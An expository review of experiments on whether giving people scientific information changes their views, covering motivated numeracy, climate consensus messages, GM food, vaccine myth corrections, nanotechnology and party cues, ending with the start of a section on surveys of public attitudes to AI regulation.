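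When people learn about a subject and change their minds about it, the learning may not be the cause. Radrizzani and colleagues describe research on students who were taught genetics and evolution. Those whose understanding improved more also came to accept evolution more, as the deficit model would predict. But in follow-up work, the students who accepted evolution could not give evidence for it and instead referred to people they trusted who accepted it, including their teachers.

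## Experiments on whether reasoning ability serves group loyalty

Kahan argues that science-literate Americans are widely divided because able reasoners defend their group's position. If he is right, teaching people to weigh evidence would deepen the disagreement, which would be worse for the deficit model than if information had no effect. Testing his explanation requires an experiment in which people of opposite politics read the same evidence and the researchers know the correct interpretation.

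### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known experiment is in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017). In spring 2013 they tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults with nine problems, and asked about their party and ideology. Each participant then read about one invented study. In one version, medical researchers gave a new cream to some patients with skin rashes and not to others, and after two weeks counted how many in each group had got better or worse. Participants saw the four counts in this table, but not the percentages in the last column. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not.

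| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 / 298 = 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 107 / 128 = 84% |

A fair test of the cream compares the share of each group that got better, which was 75% of the patients who used it and 84% of those who did not. Most people instead start with the 223 patients who used the cream and recovered. That number is about three times the 75 who used it and did not recover, and about twice the 107 who recovered without it, so both comparisons suggest that the cream works. But the first leaves out the untreated patients, many of whom also recovered, and the second doesn't account for the treated group being more than twice as large. Kahan and his co-authors chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. For other participants they swapped the column headings,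 which made the cream effective and the shortcuts misleading in the opposite direction.

The gun-control version used the same four numbers. Its rows were cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not, and its columns were cities where crime rose and cities where it fell. If the left-hand column is "crime increased", crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and only 16% of those without one, so the table supports the ban. A hasty reader sees that crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban and concludes that bans cause crime.

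A conservative who dislikes gun control has no reason to recheck a table that seems to confirm his view. A liberal does, but she will find the mistake only if she is good with numbers. If both behave this way, numeracy will help people mainly when the correct answer suits their side, so the most numerate people will be the most divided.

The results fitted this prediction. Of all participants, 59% chose the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, accuracy rose with numeracy, reaching 75% in the top tenth, and politics made no difference. On the gun ban problem, Kahan and his co-authors used a statistical model to compare liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans who had read the same table. Among those who had solved seven numeracy problems, people whose side the correct answer favoured were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than people on the other side. Among those who had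 solved three, the difference was 25 points. Greater numeracy raised accuracy by 21 points for conservatives and 32 for liberals when the correct answer favoured their side. When it favoured the other side, the gains were 3 and 11 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The claim about ability depends on the 20-point difference between 45 and 25, which has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could be as low as 4 or as high as 36. The experiment also covered only one political issue. Participants of all political outlooks were more likely to answer correctly when the table showed the ban increasing crime, by about 26 points for an average person. Kahan and his co-authors had not predicted this, and suggested that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban to fail. If so, people's expectations affected how they read the table, whether or not their group shared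 them.

### Attempts to repeat the result

One of the first attempts to replicate Kahan's finding led to a dispute over what counts as a replication. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported that people misread tables in favour of their own side, but that more numerate people did not do so more than others. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces the emails that followed and sides with Kahan, who objected that the study was too small and its participants too alike to test his finding. The researchers at first agreed that "replication" was the wrong word, but one of them later defended the term.

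The psychologist Mark Brandt explained the problem in *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's own project. He pointed out that the sample was 66 students, of whom 1% were conservative. Having each student solve several problems makes it easier to detect differences between problems, but it doesn't help to detect differences between numerate and less numerate conservatives when there are hardly any conservatives.

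Later studies were much larger. A Swedish group led by Persson tested 3,000 people in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). The group filed its hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, so it couldn't pick whichever analysis gave a striking result. It found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political divide, according to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024).

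*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) is the strongest test. Kahan and Peters had argued that replications failed because they relied on small samples of volunteers who did not resemble the American public. Stagnaro's team therefore used a panel that a research organisation had selected at random from the whole population, and checked with one of the original authors that this panel would meet the objection. The 2,355 participants each read about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. The tables used the same numbers as the original study.

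People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer when it suited their politics, but numeracy did not increase this gap. A given gain in numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by 11.1 points when the answer suited their politics and by 11.0 points when it went against them. On Kahan's account, the second figure should have been close to zero.

On gun control alone, the pattern was reversed. The less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, and the more numerate half only 2 points. That reversal could be chance (P = 0.089), since an even split of the sample would mean only about 470 people per issue, slightly fewer than the roughly 550 who read about guns in the original study. Taxation was the only issue that leaned the way Kahan's team would expect, and that could also be chance (P = 0.069). The combined result for all five issues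 is more reliable than the result for either issue alone.

Stagnaro and colleagues reviewed earlier replication attempts by other teams and counted one success (in an Australian sample), six failures, and three mixed results, including the Swedish study. Some of the failures, including Ballarini and Sloman's, deserve little weight. Kahan's group had also reported a successful replication with a large online sample.

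Sample quality can no longer explain the failed replications, and how researchers measured identity is a weak explanation. The original effect appeared with party and ideology, which the replications also measured. Kahan and his co-authors used those measures for simplicity and wrote that cultural worldview, their preferred measure, gave "even more dramatic" results. An online experiment with 1,202 Americans, published in 2020, also measured worldview and found no effect of numeracy on the tilt with either measure. However, its participants were volunteers and more numerate than the original sample.

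Partisan division over an issue does not necessarily lead people to misread data about it. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire and co-workers (2022) showed 1,114 people tables about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine, all bitterly partisan subjects at the time. They found no meaningful difference in accuracy between Democrats and Republicans on any of them.

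### Climate change without the mechanism

Failing to find the effect with gun tables does not rule it out for climate change, where the survey pattern is best established. A 2022 study of the US population in *American Psychologist* found that the political divide over climate change was widest among the most science-literate. To test the supposed cause, the researchers examined how participants interpreted evidence about climate change and revised their beliefs over repeated rounds. They found little sign that science literacy led people to interpret evidence in a more biased way.

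This result damages Kahan's explanation more than another failed gun experiment would, because the people in this study were divided in the way the explanation is meant to account for, and the researchers still found little support for the mechanism. The study shows only that the science-literate are not noticeably more biased than others, not that they are free of bias.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports a less conclusive experiment, in which participants judged the results of two fictitious studies. Their judgements leaned towards the views they already held. More numerate participants were better at telling the two results apart. Numeracy did not significantly change how far participants leaned towards their own views, but the data were too weak to show that it had no effect.

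### How reasonable people can move apart

Something else must then explain why the best-informed are the most divided. People may start from different beliefs, or trust different sources, and drift apart even though each responds sensibly to the evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argued in *Bayesian or biased?* that most experiments on biased reasoning could not rule this out. They cite Druckman and McGrath (2019), who raised the same problem with research on climate change opinions, where people who want to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible can look just like people defending a side.

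Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a rational person revises a belief. It multiplies the person's prior odds on a claim by how likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that a gun ban reduces crime, or odds of 1 to 1. They both read an institute's report concluding that it does.

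- Ana trusts the institute. She thinks it would reach this conclusion 80% of the time if bans worked and 20% of the time if they didn't. The ratio is 80/20 = 4, so her odds become 4 to 1, and she now thinks there is an 80% chance that the ban works.
- Ben thinks the institute belongs to gun-control campaigners who would publish this conclusion 90% of the time either way. The ratio is 90/90 = 1, so he stays at 50%.

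The two started in agreement and are now 30 points apart, though neither made a reasoning error. Ben would move in the opposite direction only if he thought the institute was more likely to praise bans that fail than bans that work. If he thought it had a 40% chance of praising a ban that works and a 60% chance of praising one that doesn't, his confidence that the ban works would drop to 40%. That is a stranger belief about a source, so two people moving in opposite directions after the same report is better evidence of bias than only one of them moving.

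What a source reports can also change how much people trust it. Suppose instead that Ana starts out 90% sure that bans work and Ben 10% sure. Both think the institute is equally likely to be careful, and so right 90% of the time, or useless, and so right half the time. When it reports that bans work, Ana's belief rises to 95% and Ben's to 21%. Ana now thinks there is a 62% chance that the institute is careful, but Ben thinks there is only a 26% chance, because it has told him something he had good reason to think false. Their views on guns are slightly closer, but they now disagree about how far to trust the institute, and its next report will move Ben less. People who read a great deal go through this many times, so they may end up trusting very different sources without ever having reasoned unfairly.

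An experimenter who only asked Ben to rate the report would think he was dismissing evidence he disliked, when he had doubled his estimate of the probability that the ban works. The psychologist Ziva Kunda found something like this in a 1987 study that Tappin and colleagues describe. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women, but they still considerably raised their estimates of their own chance of getting it.

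The same difficulty affects an experiment Kahan published in 2013. He told some participants that people who accept climate change score higher on a test of open-minded thinking, and told others that sceptics score higher. Participants thought the test more valid when told that their own side scored higher, and this effect was strongest among those who scored highest themselves. Kahan interpreted this as able people defending their group. But someone who has long thought climate sceptics careless has a reason to doubt a test that rates them as more open-minded, just as Ben had a reason to doubt the institute. Changing whether the result suits a person's politics also changes whether it fits their other beliefs, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

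### Telling bias from reasonable disagreement

Ben is biased if his trust in the report depends on its conclusion. If he would have given the same institute Ana's 80 and 20 had it found that bans fail, his distrust came from his politics rather than from anything he knew about the institute. To detect this, a researcher could ask people how reliable a source is before they know what it found and then randomly vary the finding, or could fix the source's reliability and tell everyone what it is.

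In their first study, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand showed 501 Americans 16 political statements, half favourable to Democrats and half to Republicans, and asked how likely each was to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, a signal they knew was right two times in three. They later rated every statement again. Someone who had thought a statement 50% likely and then saw TRUE should have moved to 67%, and someone who started at 20% should have moved to 33%, whichever party the statement helped. In a second study, the researchers instead asked participants how informative they thought the signals were, and used the answers to calculate how far their ratings should have moved.

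In both studies, people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes. The researchers found little evidence that these people strayed further from Bayes' rule in their own party's favour. However, using such precise signals made the experiments less realistic. A signal that is right two times in three has no author to distrust and no argument to pick apart, which is where a clever partisan would have most scope for bias. The studies show that good reasoners treat a neutral signal fairly, but they provide less evidence about how those people treat a newspaper article.

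Political bias in the table experiments is harder to defend on Bayesian grounds, because participants are asked what the figures show, and prior beliefs have no bearing on whether 75% is less than 84%. Ben can distrust the institute completely and still read its table correctly. But some participants may instead answer whether gun bans really reduce crime. To check for this, Stagnaro and colleagues recorded participants' prior beliefs about the issue. Participants were 6 points more accurate when the correct answer agreed with those beliefs. With beliefs held constant, they were still 8.1 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with 9.3 points without that control. Most of the political bias remained, although a rough measure of prior beliefs might not remove all of their influence.

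Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 volunteers, of whom 53% were Democrats and 21% Republicans, and came to a different conclusion. Numeracy did not widen the divide between political groups, but it made people more accurate when the table matched their earlier opinion, even when the table was about skin cream. Because skin cream is not a political issue, Yu and Opfer concluded that people were protecting their beliefs rather than their party.

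They had not planned this analysis in advance, and Stagnaro's larger and more representative sample showed no such link between numeracy and prior beliefs. The results are also odd if participants were protecting their beliefs. On guns, participants were right 50% of the time when the table supported their opinion and 52% when it contradicted it. On the skin cream, the figures were 37% and 61%, so participants made more mistakes when the table supported their opinion. The finding gives some support to the idea that specific beliefs matter apart from loyalty, but little support to any one account of how they matter.

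Researchers can also test why people misread a table by doing the arithmetic for them. This should make little difference if people refuse to accept an unwelcome conclusion, but a large one if they fall back on what they already believe because the sums are hard. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, using a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for Islamic extremism. Participants attempted the problem once without help and again with it.

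On the first attempt, participants were more accurate when the correct answer suited their ideology. In an experiment with 974 British participants, explaining how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly. In a second experiment, the researchers added the percentages to the table, and the bias fell substantially. In an earlier study, Yu and Opfer found that 56% of people answered correctly when the figures were drawn as number lines, compared with 43% for the table. The lines helped about as much with questions about guns as with questions about skin cream.

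Simpler numbers alone may not be enough, since participants in the 2020 online experiment still favoured their own side when given an easy version of the tables. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that those people still had to realise that they needed proportions and then work them out. Ready-made percentages remove both steps, and most of the people who had misread the table in their own side's favour did not have to change their politics to read it correctly.

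## Experiments that give people the facts on older issues

Researchers have tested whether learning more changes people's minds by giving them information about climate change, GM food, vaccines and nanotechnology. Information can change factual belief, concern, policy support and action, each a less direct effect of the message than the one before. An experiment that measures only factual belief can therefore make information look more powerful than it is.

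Many of these experiments report effects in standard deviations, often labeled Cohen's d. An effect of 0.5 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, and an effect of 0.1 would move them only to the 54th.

### Telling people how many climate scientists agree

The most heavily tested information about climate change is the consensus message, a short statement that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the climate. Most people guess a lower figure. In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and three co-authors proposed the gateway belief model. In this model, people who raise their estimate of the consensus become surer that warming is happening and that humans cause it, and worry about it more, which increases their support for public action.

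Their experiment had 1,104 American participants, of whom 989 saw some version of the message and 115 did not. The message raised people's estimates of the consensus by 12.8 percentage points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and called the gateway an illusion. According to *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2017), he argued that people who saw the message ended up with much the same climate beliefs, worry and policy support as people who did not, so the model had no effect to explain, and that the later links in the chain were only correlations.

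Invented numbers can illustrate the complaint about correlations. Suppose the message raises estimates of the consensus by 10 points, and each extra point goes with a rise of 0.02 in worry. The model's estimate of the message's effect on worry is then 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The 10 is safely causal because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. The 0.02 comes from comparing people whose estimates moved by different amounts, and the researchers did not assign those amounts at random. People who readily accept the 97% figure may readily accept other claims about the climate too.

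Van der Linden and his co-authors replied that Kahan had compared the groups only after the message. When they compared how much each person had changed, they found that the message had significantly raised worry and the belief that humans cause warming. They blamed the weaker results for the other two outcomes largely on the tiny control group. They also argued that an effect passing through several steps can be real even when the overall effect is too small to detect. That statistical point is correct, but measuring changes within each person doesn't remove the problem that some people are easier to persuade than others.

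A replication with 6,301 Americans, split evenly between message and control groups, was more informative than either argument. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) later tested the same message on online volunteers across six continents. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between people who read the message and those who did not.

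| Outcome | United States, 6,301 people | 27 countries, 7,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the scientific consensus | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that warming is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

All five American effects were statistically significant, so the message does change more than people's estimate of the consensus. Kahan's doubts about the size of the effect are better supported. The message raised estimates of the consensus by about 16 points but support for public action by only 0.08 of a point on a seven-point scale, equivalent to one person in twelve moving up one point. Van der Linden and colleagues answer that this is a good result for a single reading of a brief statement, and that small shifts add up across a population. It is less certain that they also add up when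 the message is repeated, because Većkalov and colleagues found that the message had less effect on people who already knew it.

The 27-country study found slight evidence against any effect on support for public action. Its volunteers had less to learn, since on average they already put the consensus at about 85%, and 68% of them had a degree. But earlier research had similar results. Two meta-analyses cited in the study found that consensus messages raise estimates of the consensus by about 0.56 standard deviations and climate attitudes by about 0.1. One of them, which also covered other kinds of message, found no effect on support for public action.

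In the international results, people on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists changed their estimates of the scientific consensus at least as much as others did, apparently because they had started further from the true figure. This contradicts Kahan's prediction that news of a consensus would drive people with different worldviews further apart. But people can accept that scientists agree and still disagree with them, as many Americans do on evolution.

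For the same reason, a strong correlation between perceived consensus and opinion can mislead. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, asked 699 Polish adults what share of medical scientists considered COVID-19 vaccines safe. Their answers correlated at 0.69 with the belief that the vaccines worked. In two further experiments, which brought the total to 2,362 people, a consensus message raised the estimates but had no significant effect on attitudes to vaccines or on the intention to get one. Experiments of that size could easily miss an effect of 0.05 or 0.1, so they don't refute the gateway model, but they rule out an effect as large as the correlation suggests.

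### Letters, bad news and planted trees

The consensus message could be a poor choice of information. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, asked behavioural scientists to propose better messages and tested 11 of them in one experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Only some supplied facts. Others frightened people about the consequences of climate change, related those consequences to people's own lives, or had people write a letter about their climate efforts for a child to read in the future. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

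Making climate change seem closer raised belief in it the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The letter raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Frightening people made them about 12% more willing to share climate information on social media. Belief in climate change averaged about 86 and policy support about 72, which left limited room for improvement. But the gains in policy support came mostly from people who already believed in climate change, and most of the 11 approaches did little to change the policy views of sceptics, who had the most room for improvement.

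To measure action, the researchers gave participants the option of a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for particular combinations. Each completed page, up to eight, funded the planting of a real tree. None of the 11 interventions increased the number of trees, and several reduced it. People who supported climate policy more strongly planted more trees, but interventions that raised policy support did not increase tree planting.

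Fatigue may be part of the reason, since the interventions that took longest were the ones that reduced planting. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, five interventions, including a consensus message, were associated with more trees planted. They hadn't planned that analysis in advance, though, and half the participants had completed all eight pages. Behavioural scientists who tried to predict the results for planting did no better than a simple rule that no intervention would work.

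### Teaching the science of GM food

The deficit model recommends teaching people, and a single message is a weak version of that. GM food is a natural place to try teaching, because surveys supported the model most on that subject.

In 2019 the psychologist Jonathon McPhetres and his colleagues tested whether teaching people about GM technology changes their attitudes to GM food. Their surveys in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands had shown that knowledge of GM technology predicted attitudes better than general science knowledge did. They then ran a five-week experiment in which some students learned the science behind the technology. Those students became more positive about GM food, more willing to eat it and less likely to call it risky. This is among the better evidence for the deficit model, because the information changed concern and stated willingness to act as well as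 factual belief. But the students may have sensed which answers their teacher hoped for, and most opponents of GM food will never take such a course.

Shorter messages have also had some effect. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus* describes a randomised experiment that compared statements describing high or low agreement among scientists about GM food or climate change (97% or 63% for climate). It reports that changes in how much agreement people perceived changed their beliefs on both subjects. Van der Linden and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which a message that scientists agree GM food is safe had less effect on people who were already sceptical, but did not make them more hostile.

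Some opponents may be unmoved by such messages because their objection isn't about risk. In 2016 Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed 859 Americans and found that 64% opposed GM food. Of those opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however small the risks. Scott and her colleagues called these people moral absolutists, and linked their opposition to disgust. They made up about 45% of everyone surveyed. If that share of the public really thinks this way, explaining to them that GM food is safe won't address their objection.

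Critics disputed what the answers meant. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argued that people's beliefs about harm predicted their moral judgements far better than disgust did. Edward Royzman and his colleagues argued that opposition to GM food still rests on expected consequences. Someone convinced that GM food causes cancer has trouble imagining a version with almost no risk, and may tick "prohibit it anyway" to show how strongly they feel. McPhetres's experiment fits this reading better, since the students became less opposed as they learned, though they may have included few determined opponents.

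People's stated views on GM food are also a poor guide to what they buy. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* (Lucht, 2015), a review by an employee of a Swiss industry association, describes experiments in which researchers sold fruit at real roadside stalls under the labels "organic", "conventional" and "spray-free GM". With the GM fruit at a discount and the organic fruit at a premium, 36% of German sales were of the GM fruit, although only 12% of Germans answering a questionnaire about the same fruit and prices had chosen it. The questionnaire therefore overstated resistance to GM fruit, and the researchers suggested this was because people are reluctant to admit to buying something their neighbours disapprove of.

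### Correcting myths about vaccines

A person who accepts that a vaccine is safe can easily act on that belief by getting it. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested whether correcting a false belief about vaccines leads people to get vaccinated.

In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014), Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues report a trial conducted in the summer of 2011 with a nationally representative sample of 1,759 American parents. Some read an explanation, taken almost word for word from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) does not cause autism. Others read about the dangers of the diseases, saw pictures of sick children, or read a mother's account of how her baby nearly died of measles. A control group read about the costs and benefits of feeding birds.

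The correction reduced the false belief that some vaccines cause autism. Among the third of parents least favourable to vaccines, the share who strongly agreed with that claim fell from 8.9% to 5.1%, but the share who said they would be very likely to give the vaccine to a future child also fell, from 70% to 45%. None of the frightening material raised the intention to vaccinate. The pictures strengthened the belief in a link with autism, and the mother's story made parents more worried about side effects.

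In *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (2015), Nyhan and Reifler found the same pattern among 1,000 American adults in October 2012, 43% of whom believed that the flu vaccine can give people flu. A correction, again adapted from the CDC, reduced that belief from 39% to 27% among people with little concern about side effects, and from 70% to 51% among people with a lot. It had no significant effect on whether the less concerned group intended to get vaccinated. In the more concerned group, the share who said they were likely to get vaccinated fell from 46% to 27%.

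Nyhan and Reifler suggest that when worried people lose one reason for avoiding the vaccine, they think of others. If so, their decision never depended on the false belief, and correcting myths one at a time will not change it. That would fit the identity account, but it would also fit a person who has had a bad experience with doctors and cites autism because it is the easiest reason to give. The researchers cannot tell which explanation is right, because they did not observe what participants were thinking.

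The evidence that corrections lower intentions to vaccinate is also weaker than the evidence that they reduce false beliefs. The least favourable third of the MMR sample was divided among five groups, with roughly 120 parents in each. In the flu trial, the high-concern people were about a quarter of the sample and were divided among three groups, with around 80 in each. Nyhan and colleagues estimated that the correction's effect on the odds of vaccinating differed by a factor of 8 between the most and least favourable parents, but the plausible range ran from 1.2 to 57. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate* reports no drop in intentions among several hundred parents who were given the autism correction.

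### How often corrections backfire

A backfire effect occurs when a correction strengthens the attitude it was meant to weaken. The idea became popular after Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more certain that it did. If such effects were common, giving facts to opponents would be harmful as well as futile.

Corrections that make people more attached to a false claim appear to be rare. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tried to produce this effect on 52 political issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and found no correction that reliably caused it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people evidence for and against their views on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found that people generally moved a little toward the evidence, whatever they had thought before.

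Climate research followed a similar pattern. According to van der Linden and colleagues, one experiment found that a consensus message backfired among Americans with extreme free-market views, but a larger American sample did not show the effect. They claim that no group across the political spectrum moves away from the consensus on average, not that backfire never happens. The megastudy results leave some room for exceptions, since frightening messages reduced policy support among people with low or middling belief in climate change.

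In both of Nyhan and Reifler's vaccine trials, belief in the myth fell, even among the most worried people, so there was no backfire on factual belief. The backfire was in the intention to vaccinate, which Wood and Porter were not testing. More commonly, corrections disappoint by changing the belief and nothing else. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, for instance, compared three strategies for countering vaccine myths, including a booklet that set ten myths beside the facts, and reported that all three failed.

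### Telling people what doctors think

A Czech experiment is the best counterexample to the pattern of fading effects. In early 2021, as COVID-19 vaccines were becoming available, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors through their professional chamber and found that 90% intended to get vaccinated or already had been, and 89% trusted the approved vaccines. They then asked a broadly representative sample of 2,101 Czech adults to guess those figures. The most common guess for each was 50%, and about nine in ten people guessed too low.

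Half of the 2,101 participants then saw three charts of what the doctors had said. Two weeks later, their estimates of doctors' views were 5 to 6 points higher than the control group's, and the share who intended to get vaccinated was about 3 points higher. From July, when every adult could get the vaccine, people who had seen the charts were about 4 points more likely to have had it, and the gap remained until the study ended in November. Between 70% and 75% of the control group had been vaccinated, so the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by about 13 to 16%. To check that participants weren't saying what the researchers wanted to hear, a separate polling company asked the same people about their vaccination status, and only two contradicted an earlier claim to be vaccinated.

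A lasting effect on behaviour from one set of charts deserves some scrutiny. The estimate ranges from 3.5 to 4.4 points depending on the statistical controls, and by a rough calculation from the published significance levels, the true effect could be below 1 point or above 7. It is also odd that a shift of 5 or 6 points in people's estimates of doctors' views would shift vaccination by 4 points. The charts may have worked partly in other ways, for example by reassuring people who then forgot the exact figures within a fortnight.

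The consensus message had no detectable effect on attitudes in Poland, which may be largely because it came later than the Czech one. The Czech participants saw the charts before most of them could get a vaccine, when many had not yet had to decide. The Polish experiments ran in December 2021 and June 2022, when vaccines had long been free and available and over 40% of Poles had still not had one. By then, most people whom a survey of doctors could have persuaded had probably already been vaccinated. The Czech gains came mainly from people who had not been intending to get vaccinated and from people who had underestimated doctors' support.

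The charts also showed people the opinions of doctors, whom most of them already trusted, rather than any biology, at a time when the media were giving sceptical and supportive experts similar space. This supplied missing information, as the deficit model recommends, but the information works only if people trust doctors, as Wynne's account would suggest. Each person could also act on it alone by booking a free appointment, and get most of the benefit. Someone who becomes more worried about the climate after reading a consensus message has no comparable action to take.

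### Nanotechnology, before anyone had taken sides

People in all these experiments had heard arguments about the subject for years. Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, was less familiar. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010) reviews annual American surveys in which between 37% and 49% of people said they had heard nothing about it. News coverage was sparse, and no political party had made nanotechnology an issue.

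Surveys had found that people who said they knew about nanotechnology were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, and many observers concluded that support would grow as more people learned about it. Kahan, Braman and three colleagues tested this in an experiment with just over 1,800 Americans, published in 2009. Some participants got only a brief definition of nanotechnology. Others also read two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks. All participants then said whether they thought the benefits or the risks were greater.

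Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians gave similar answers when they had read only the definition. Among people who had read the balanced information, hierarchical individualists leaned towards the benefits and egalitarian communitarians towards the risks. The information had almost no average effect on how favourable people were (b in the regression formula), but it had a clear effect on the gap between the groups (d). The experiment is also the best evidence that worldview can divide people without party cues, since no politicians had told anyone what to think about nanotechnology.

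Other experiments from the same period found influences besides worldview. In one survey that Besley describes, researchers gave people a few paragraphs of basic information. Men, Republicans and people who had gone beyond high school were the most likely to move from having no opinion to thinking that the benefits were greater than the risks. The result for Republicans resembles Kahan's finding, but education is not a worldview. In another experiment, researchers described nanotechnology in ten different ways. Descriptions that covered only risks or only benefits shifted people's judgements in the expected direction, so people were responding to the content as well as to their values.

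As far as anyone can tell, the split did not carry over to American society. In Drummond and Fischhoff's survey, education did not widen the divide over nanotechnology, although educated people presumably knew more about it. A laboratory experiment asks people to form an opinion on the spot about something they have never considered, so they may fall back on their general views about industry and regulation. Outside the laboratory, nobody pressed people for an opinion, and no movement or party gave them a reason to keep one.

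This limits how far the experiment applies to AI. By 2026 most people had used AI or heard a lot about it, so two paragraphs would not be their introduction to the subject. Worries about AI also don't all fall on one side of Kahan's scales. Individualists have reason to resist new rules on AI companies, but they may be just as alarmed by government surveillance, and hierarchists may object to chatbots that undermine parents. The nanotechnology result is a better guide to how people judge an obscure risk that sounds like a case for regulating industry, such as the risks described in some technical arguments about advanced AI. Experiments that inform people about AI risk test this directly.

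### Arguing against the party leader

Once parties take sides, loyalty may stop people from responding to arguments. Party cues clearly affect people's opinions. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* cites a series of studies that found this, including one by Hill and Huber (2019) in which people who learned how each party had voted on a bill in Congress moved their own opinions towards the position of their party's representatives. It also cites evidence that people do not always follow their party blindly.

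People who follow cues from their party may still respond to arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for a policy is 50 on a 100-point scale. A good argument for it adds 4 points when people see it alone, and learning that their party's leader opposes it subtracts 6. If people weigh the two separately, support among those who see both should be 50 + 4 − 6 = 48. If loyalty makes them ignore the argument, it should be 44, the same as among people who saw only the leader's position. The leader's position lowers support in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an experiment that randomises arguments and cues separately.

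In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 current policy issues. They told some participants that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the message's position. The leaders' positions moved people, often by more than the messages did, but the messages were just as persuasive to people who were told their leader disagreed. This held across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (2024) and got the same results.

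In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand describes partisans as treating a leader's position and an argument as two separate pieces of evidence. Someone who trusts their party and also reads the argument would do roughly the same under Bayes' rule. Rand's account also suggests that persuading people across party lines is slow but not hopeless. If an argument raises support by 4 points and the leader's opposition lowers it by 6, support still ends up below where it started.

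In the experiment, however, the leaders' position came without reasons or talking points. Outside it, a party usually supplies both, and sympathetic broadcasters repeat them for months, so a person may hear the answer to an argument before the argument itself. Van der Linden and colleagues similarly note that misleading counterclaims can cancel the effect of the consensus message, and that warning people beforehand about the tactics behind such claims helps protect it.

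## Surveys on AI: knowledge, party, values and trust as predictors

The parties' positions on AI are newer and less fixed than their positions on climate change or gun control, so surveys on AI are more likely to show how knowledge, values and trust affect opinion before party leaders influence it. Since 2021, several research teams have each tested these explanations together in one regression. Their results seem to conflict. In one survey, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. In another, people who used AI were less worried about it, and in a third, knowledge did not predict worry.

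Part of the trouble is that "knowledge" of AI can mean several things. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Most said they had a basic understanding or working knowledge of AI, and few claimed to know more. But a person might claim "working knowledge" because they understand how AI works, use it, or have heard about its risks.

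### Seven countries in one regression

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on the largest of these surveys. In December 2025 the two political scientists asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average answer was 5.28. Country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with the United States at 5.40.

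They then estimated how much support differed between people who were alike on everything else in the model. The 95% margins in the table are calculated from their standard errors.

| Groups compared | Difference in support for regulation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| See AI as a risk, against see it as an opportunity | +0.63 | ±0.15 |
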